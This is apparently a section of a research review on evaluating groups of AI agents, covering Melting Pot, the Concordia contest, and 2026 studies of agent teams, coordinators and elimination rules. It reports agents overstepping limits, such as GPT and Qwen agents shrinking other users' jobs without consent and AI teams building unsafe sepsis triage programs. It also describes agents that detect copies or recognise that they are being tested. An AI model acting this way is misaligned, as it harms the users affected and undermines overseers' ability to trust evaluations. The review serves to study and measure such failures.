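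Copies also tend to make the same choice when they have the same information. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the nine agents in each of 24 groups saw either the same random number or nine different numbers. They requested one of the two resources about equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216). But with different numbers, the requests were better spread within each group, and nine groups finished all eight of their jobs.

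Scripted partners make an agent's mistakes easier to identify, because researchers can work out the best reply exactly. When its five partners never contributed, Qwen still contributed an average of 12 units after the target was out of reach. But scripts that always make the same move can't show how partners would react to the agent being tested. Rival models can react, but the result then depends on which rivals the evaluator picks. Groups of six Qwen agents almost always missed the target, while groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent reached it in most games because Grok's large contributions covered the shortfall.

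| Background population | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the focal agent | How a population of this agent alone would do | Failures caused by one unfamiliar partner |
| Scripted partners | Departures from the best reply | How real partners would react |
| Rival models | Results in one realistic mixture | Results with other rivals |
| Exploiters | Weaknesses that an opponent could use | How often the agent would meet such an opponent |

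Tester played a similar part in Axelrod's second tournament, where it exposed the weakness of Tit for Two Tats.

### Melting Pot

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, centred on the choice of background population. Each test, or scenario, combines a "substrate" (the game world and its rules) with a background population. Developers may train their agents in the substrate but never with the background population, so the test measures how the agents perform alongside unfamiliar ones. The first release had about 85 scenarios in 21 substrates.

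Leibo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maker of self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the share may change from day to day. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in different proportions:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. This usually tests whether their cooperation survives a few unfamiliar players.
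- In visitor mode, background agents outnumber focal agents. This can test whether a newcomer picks up the conventions of the majority.
- In universalization mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

The main score is the average reward of the focal agents, excluding the background agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also specifies each player's role. Resident and visitor modes resemble the resistor and invader tests in the Moran process, except that successful agents do not multiply.

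Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods, along with a "prosocial" version of each in which the players shared their rewards. For two of the methods, the prosocial agents did about as well as the ordinary ones with their training partners in two of the coordination games, but scored much closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Prosocial agents also scored lower overall, but they were the only ones that did significantly better than random in a game about cleaning a shared river.

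The background agents did better, on average, when they met prosocial agents. Ranking agents by their effect on others would therefore have favoured the prosocial agents, although ranking by focal score favoured the ordinary ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring that effect separately, as a sign of how the agents might affect people.

They also trained an exploiter on each scenario to estimate the highest possible score. In some scenarios the exploiter did worse than ordinary agents, either because the background agents were hard to exploit or because the game required cooperation and a purely selfish agent could not succeed. An exploiter's failure to find a weakness is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

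### The Concordia contest

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which a "game master" program decides what happens when an agent tries to do something. The contest's five environments involved haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, forming an alliance between villages and competing on a reality show.

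Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. Every team had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (2024), and could change only the surrounding code, such as the agent's memory and the questions it had to answer before acting. This stopped richer teams from buying a better model. However, the results compare ways of directing one small model and provide little evidence about more capable ones.

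Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 new ones with unfamiliar background players. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in each scenario) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent" baseline. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests that they had fitted their designs to the public scenarios. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or following a convention were especially difficult.

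The five agents with the highest Elo ratings then played one another and the baseline in a final. Smith and colleagues ranked the agents in both phases by Elo and by three voting methods: Copeland's method, iterative maximal lotteries and Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs.

| Agent | Main phase: Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final: Elo | Final: all three voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
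| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 5 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | **1** | **1** |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Baseline | 16 | 15 (tied) | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 | 6 |

In the final, all four methods put the same three agents at the top, in the same order. This is good evidence that some rankings stay the same when the method changes, but the four results are not independent. The Copeland scores show that each finalist beat every finalist below it head to head. When head-to-head results contain no cycles, the three voting methods must give the same order. Only Elo could have ranked the top three differently, and it did rank the bottom three differently.

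The top three agents were consistent across all four ranking methods in the final, but not in the main phase, where cgcal ranked from second to eighth depending on the method. Smith and colleagues report the consistency without limiting it to the final.

Changing the opponents had a larger effect than changing the method. Megamind came first or tied for first under all four methods in the main phase, but finished last on Elo in the final, below a baseline that had earlier come 16th. It selects one of several "expert" personalities to counter the other players, which may have worked better against the organisers' background players than against strong entrants. Its initial lead was also small. Its 24-point Elo advantage over cgcal implied a 53% chance of beating that agent, while the ratings from the final implied a 68% chance that cgcal would beat megamind.

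### When a team is less safe than one agent

Concordia's agents had different interests, but adding agents can change behaviour even when they all share a goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical guidelines less closely.

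Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, and treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445.

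Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that could not message one another. Every agent in a team used the same Anthropic model, and most combinations of model and team structure were each run about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

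A second task reversed the order of the models, so a model's results in one team task would not have predicted its results in the other. Agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They used another model to check in the transcripts whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after a regression controlled for these three behaviours. In the recommender task, the same controls reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10. Diffusion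 of responsibility could therefore explain most of the gap in the sepsis task but little of it in the recommender task. The regression cannot prove that these behaviours caused the gap, even in the sepsis task, because the researchers observed them without assigning them.

The researchers did assign the team structures, which makes their effects easier to interpret. They tried a group chat, a safety lead who could change anyone's code, a written safety specification, and the lead and specification together.

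| Safety score above the ordinary team's, in points | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | **31.8** | 8.5 |

The combination worked best in both tasks, although it did not fully close the gap in the second. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The scores also involve a tradeoff, because a program that catches more sepsis cases costs more to run. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right balance, but someone who prefers a different balance could judge the teams differently.

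### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents working for different users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared one coordinator serving everybody with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. The gap between the two arrangements varied, as the results for two Claude models show.

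| Share of the best possible outcome | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software updates awaiting release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

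The teams failed for different reasons. When agents shared a computing budget, many in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In the personal assistant environment, the agent placing the final order had usually been sent the request, but it often placed the order before the message reached its context. Messages did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%) in the runs that allowed a comparison.

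Besides being a single agent, the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every user's request. Better instructions could make up for this. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95% when clinic agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. The coordinator's rate was 84%, but it had not received the new instructions, so the comparison does not show that teams are better.

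Group structure is therefore another design choice, alongside the mix of agents, match length and noise. It includes who can message whom, who sees what and who is responsible for the overall result. The order in which agents act can also matter. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that reordering the same agents changed approval rates by up to 59 percentage points for a small Llama model.

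The rules for handling failure matter too. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had three agents contribute to a common target and varied only the rule for whom to eliminate from the game if they fell short. Chen ran five rules in 228 settings with seven populations, each using a different model. Within each population, changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe for four of the other six models. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any setting for any population.

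### What evaluators should report

Evaluators should first specify which agents they expect in deployment, in what proportions, and in groups of what size and structure. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* shows why size matters. It simulated a population in which agents copied models that earned more. With six agents, this process favoured Qwen, which contributed least, because an agent that contributes less than the others in its group earns more than they do. With 30 agents spread across many groups, it favoured Gemini when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high. Evaluators also can't assume that a trend in small groups will continue in larger ones. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which simulated races to develop AI, behaviour did not change steadily as groups grew from three agents to five.

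If evaluators publish the score for every pairing, readers can recalculate the results for a different set of agents. For larger groups, evaluators need to publish results for each mixture of agents. The collective-risk results, for example, can be used to estimate how often groups would succeed in a large population of 5% Qwen agents and 95% Gemini agents. If groups of six formed at random, about 73.5% would contain no Qwen agent and, going by the experiment, would succeed. Another 23.2% would contain exactly one and succeed 11 times out of 30. Overall, between 82% and 85% of groups would reach the target, depending on how the few groups with more Qwen agents did, so the 5% minority would cause at least 15% of groups to fail. Readers can repeat the calculation for a different share of Qwen agents.

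Such a table grows quickly. Five models can fill six places in 210 different mixtures, and the study covered the 55 that contain only one or two models. We cannot infer from its results how a group with three or more models would do.

Evaluators should also vary match length, noise and composition together, because the effect of one can depend on the others. For example, noise changed how match length affected Tit for Tat, which a test of length alone would have missed. In Chen's results, the effects of rules and models also depended on each other. Drawing all the conditions at random for each trial, as Glynatsi, Knight and Harper did for the Prisoner's Dilemma, covers many combinations without running every one.

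Evaluators need repeated runs to separate a real effect from luck. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes from the personal assistant environment without changing anything, 45.5% succeeded. When they let only a team lead place the order, 47.4% succeeded, which would have looked like a successful repair without the plain rerun for comparison. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%, a much more convincing improvement. Even 30 runs leave a margin of error of about 18 points when the true success rate is 50%. Averages can also hide rare disasters, so Srinivasan and colleagues reported the 10th-percentile score as well as the mean.

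Finally, evaluators should report harm to others separately from rank. In the test with a shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher group scores, so ranking by score alone would reward it. A Claude model judged whether the other user had agreed, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

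### Cost, unknown fields and agents that recognise a test

Testing many groups is expensive. According to Paliskara and colleagues, running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Evaluators can reduce the cost by reusing stored matches, as Knight and colleagues did, when agents play in separate pairs, but a group of six needs new runs for each mixture. Evaluators with a limited budget can use scripted partners to find obvious faults, then spend most of the budget on the mixtures they expect in deployment. Testing a cheaper model instead is risky because results can differ widely between models. The sepsis task produced a gap of 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 59 points for Mythos Preview.

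A second objection is that nobody knows which agents will be in use next year. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become mixtures of people and AI while others come to contain only agents. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any single forecast, but evaluators can still vary the share of each type of agent in their tests, as Melting Pot does with its resident and visitor modes. They can also add exploiters to look for weaknesses that no current rival exploits, and repeat the test when the mix of agents in use changes. A hazard that appears in every population, like the rule in Chen's study that eliminates the poorest agent, deserves attention even if the future mix is uncertain.

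Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two Concordia entries tried to identify the agents around them. Sherlock, which came 23rd of 26 on Elo, looked for possible colluders and switched strategy according to whether it seemed to be in resident or visitor mode. The other, which came 20th, tried to detect its own copies and cooperate with them, much as the Southampton programs had done. Neither gained an obvious advantage from recognition, but a more capable agent might use it better.

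Unfamiliar background agents make it harder to prepare for a particular test, but an agent may still notice that it is being tested. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tests whether agents persuade, deceive or coerce one another, points out that a model that recognizes a test might behave more safely because of its training, or less safely because nothing real is at stake. Comparing the same model alone and in a team gives some protection against this, because recognizing the test can distort the difference in behavior only if it affects the two conditions differently. Evaluators can also compare test results with records of how the agents behave in actual use, with the other agents they encounter there.
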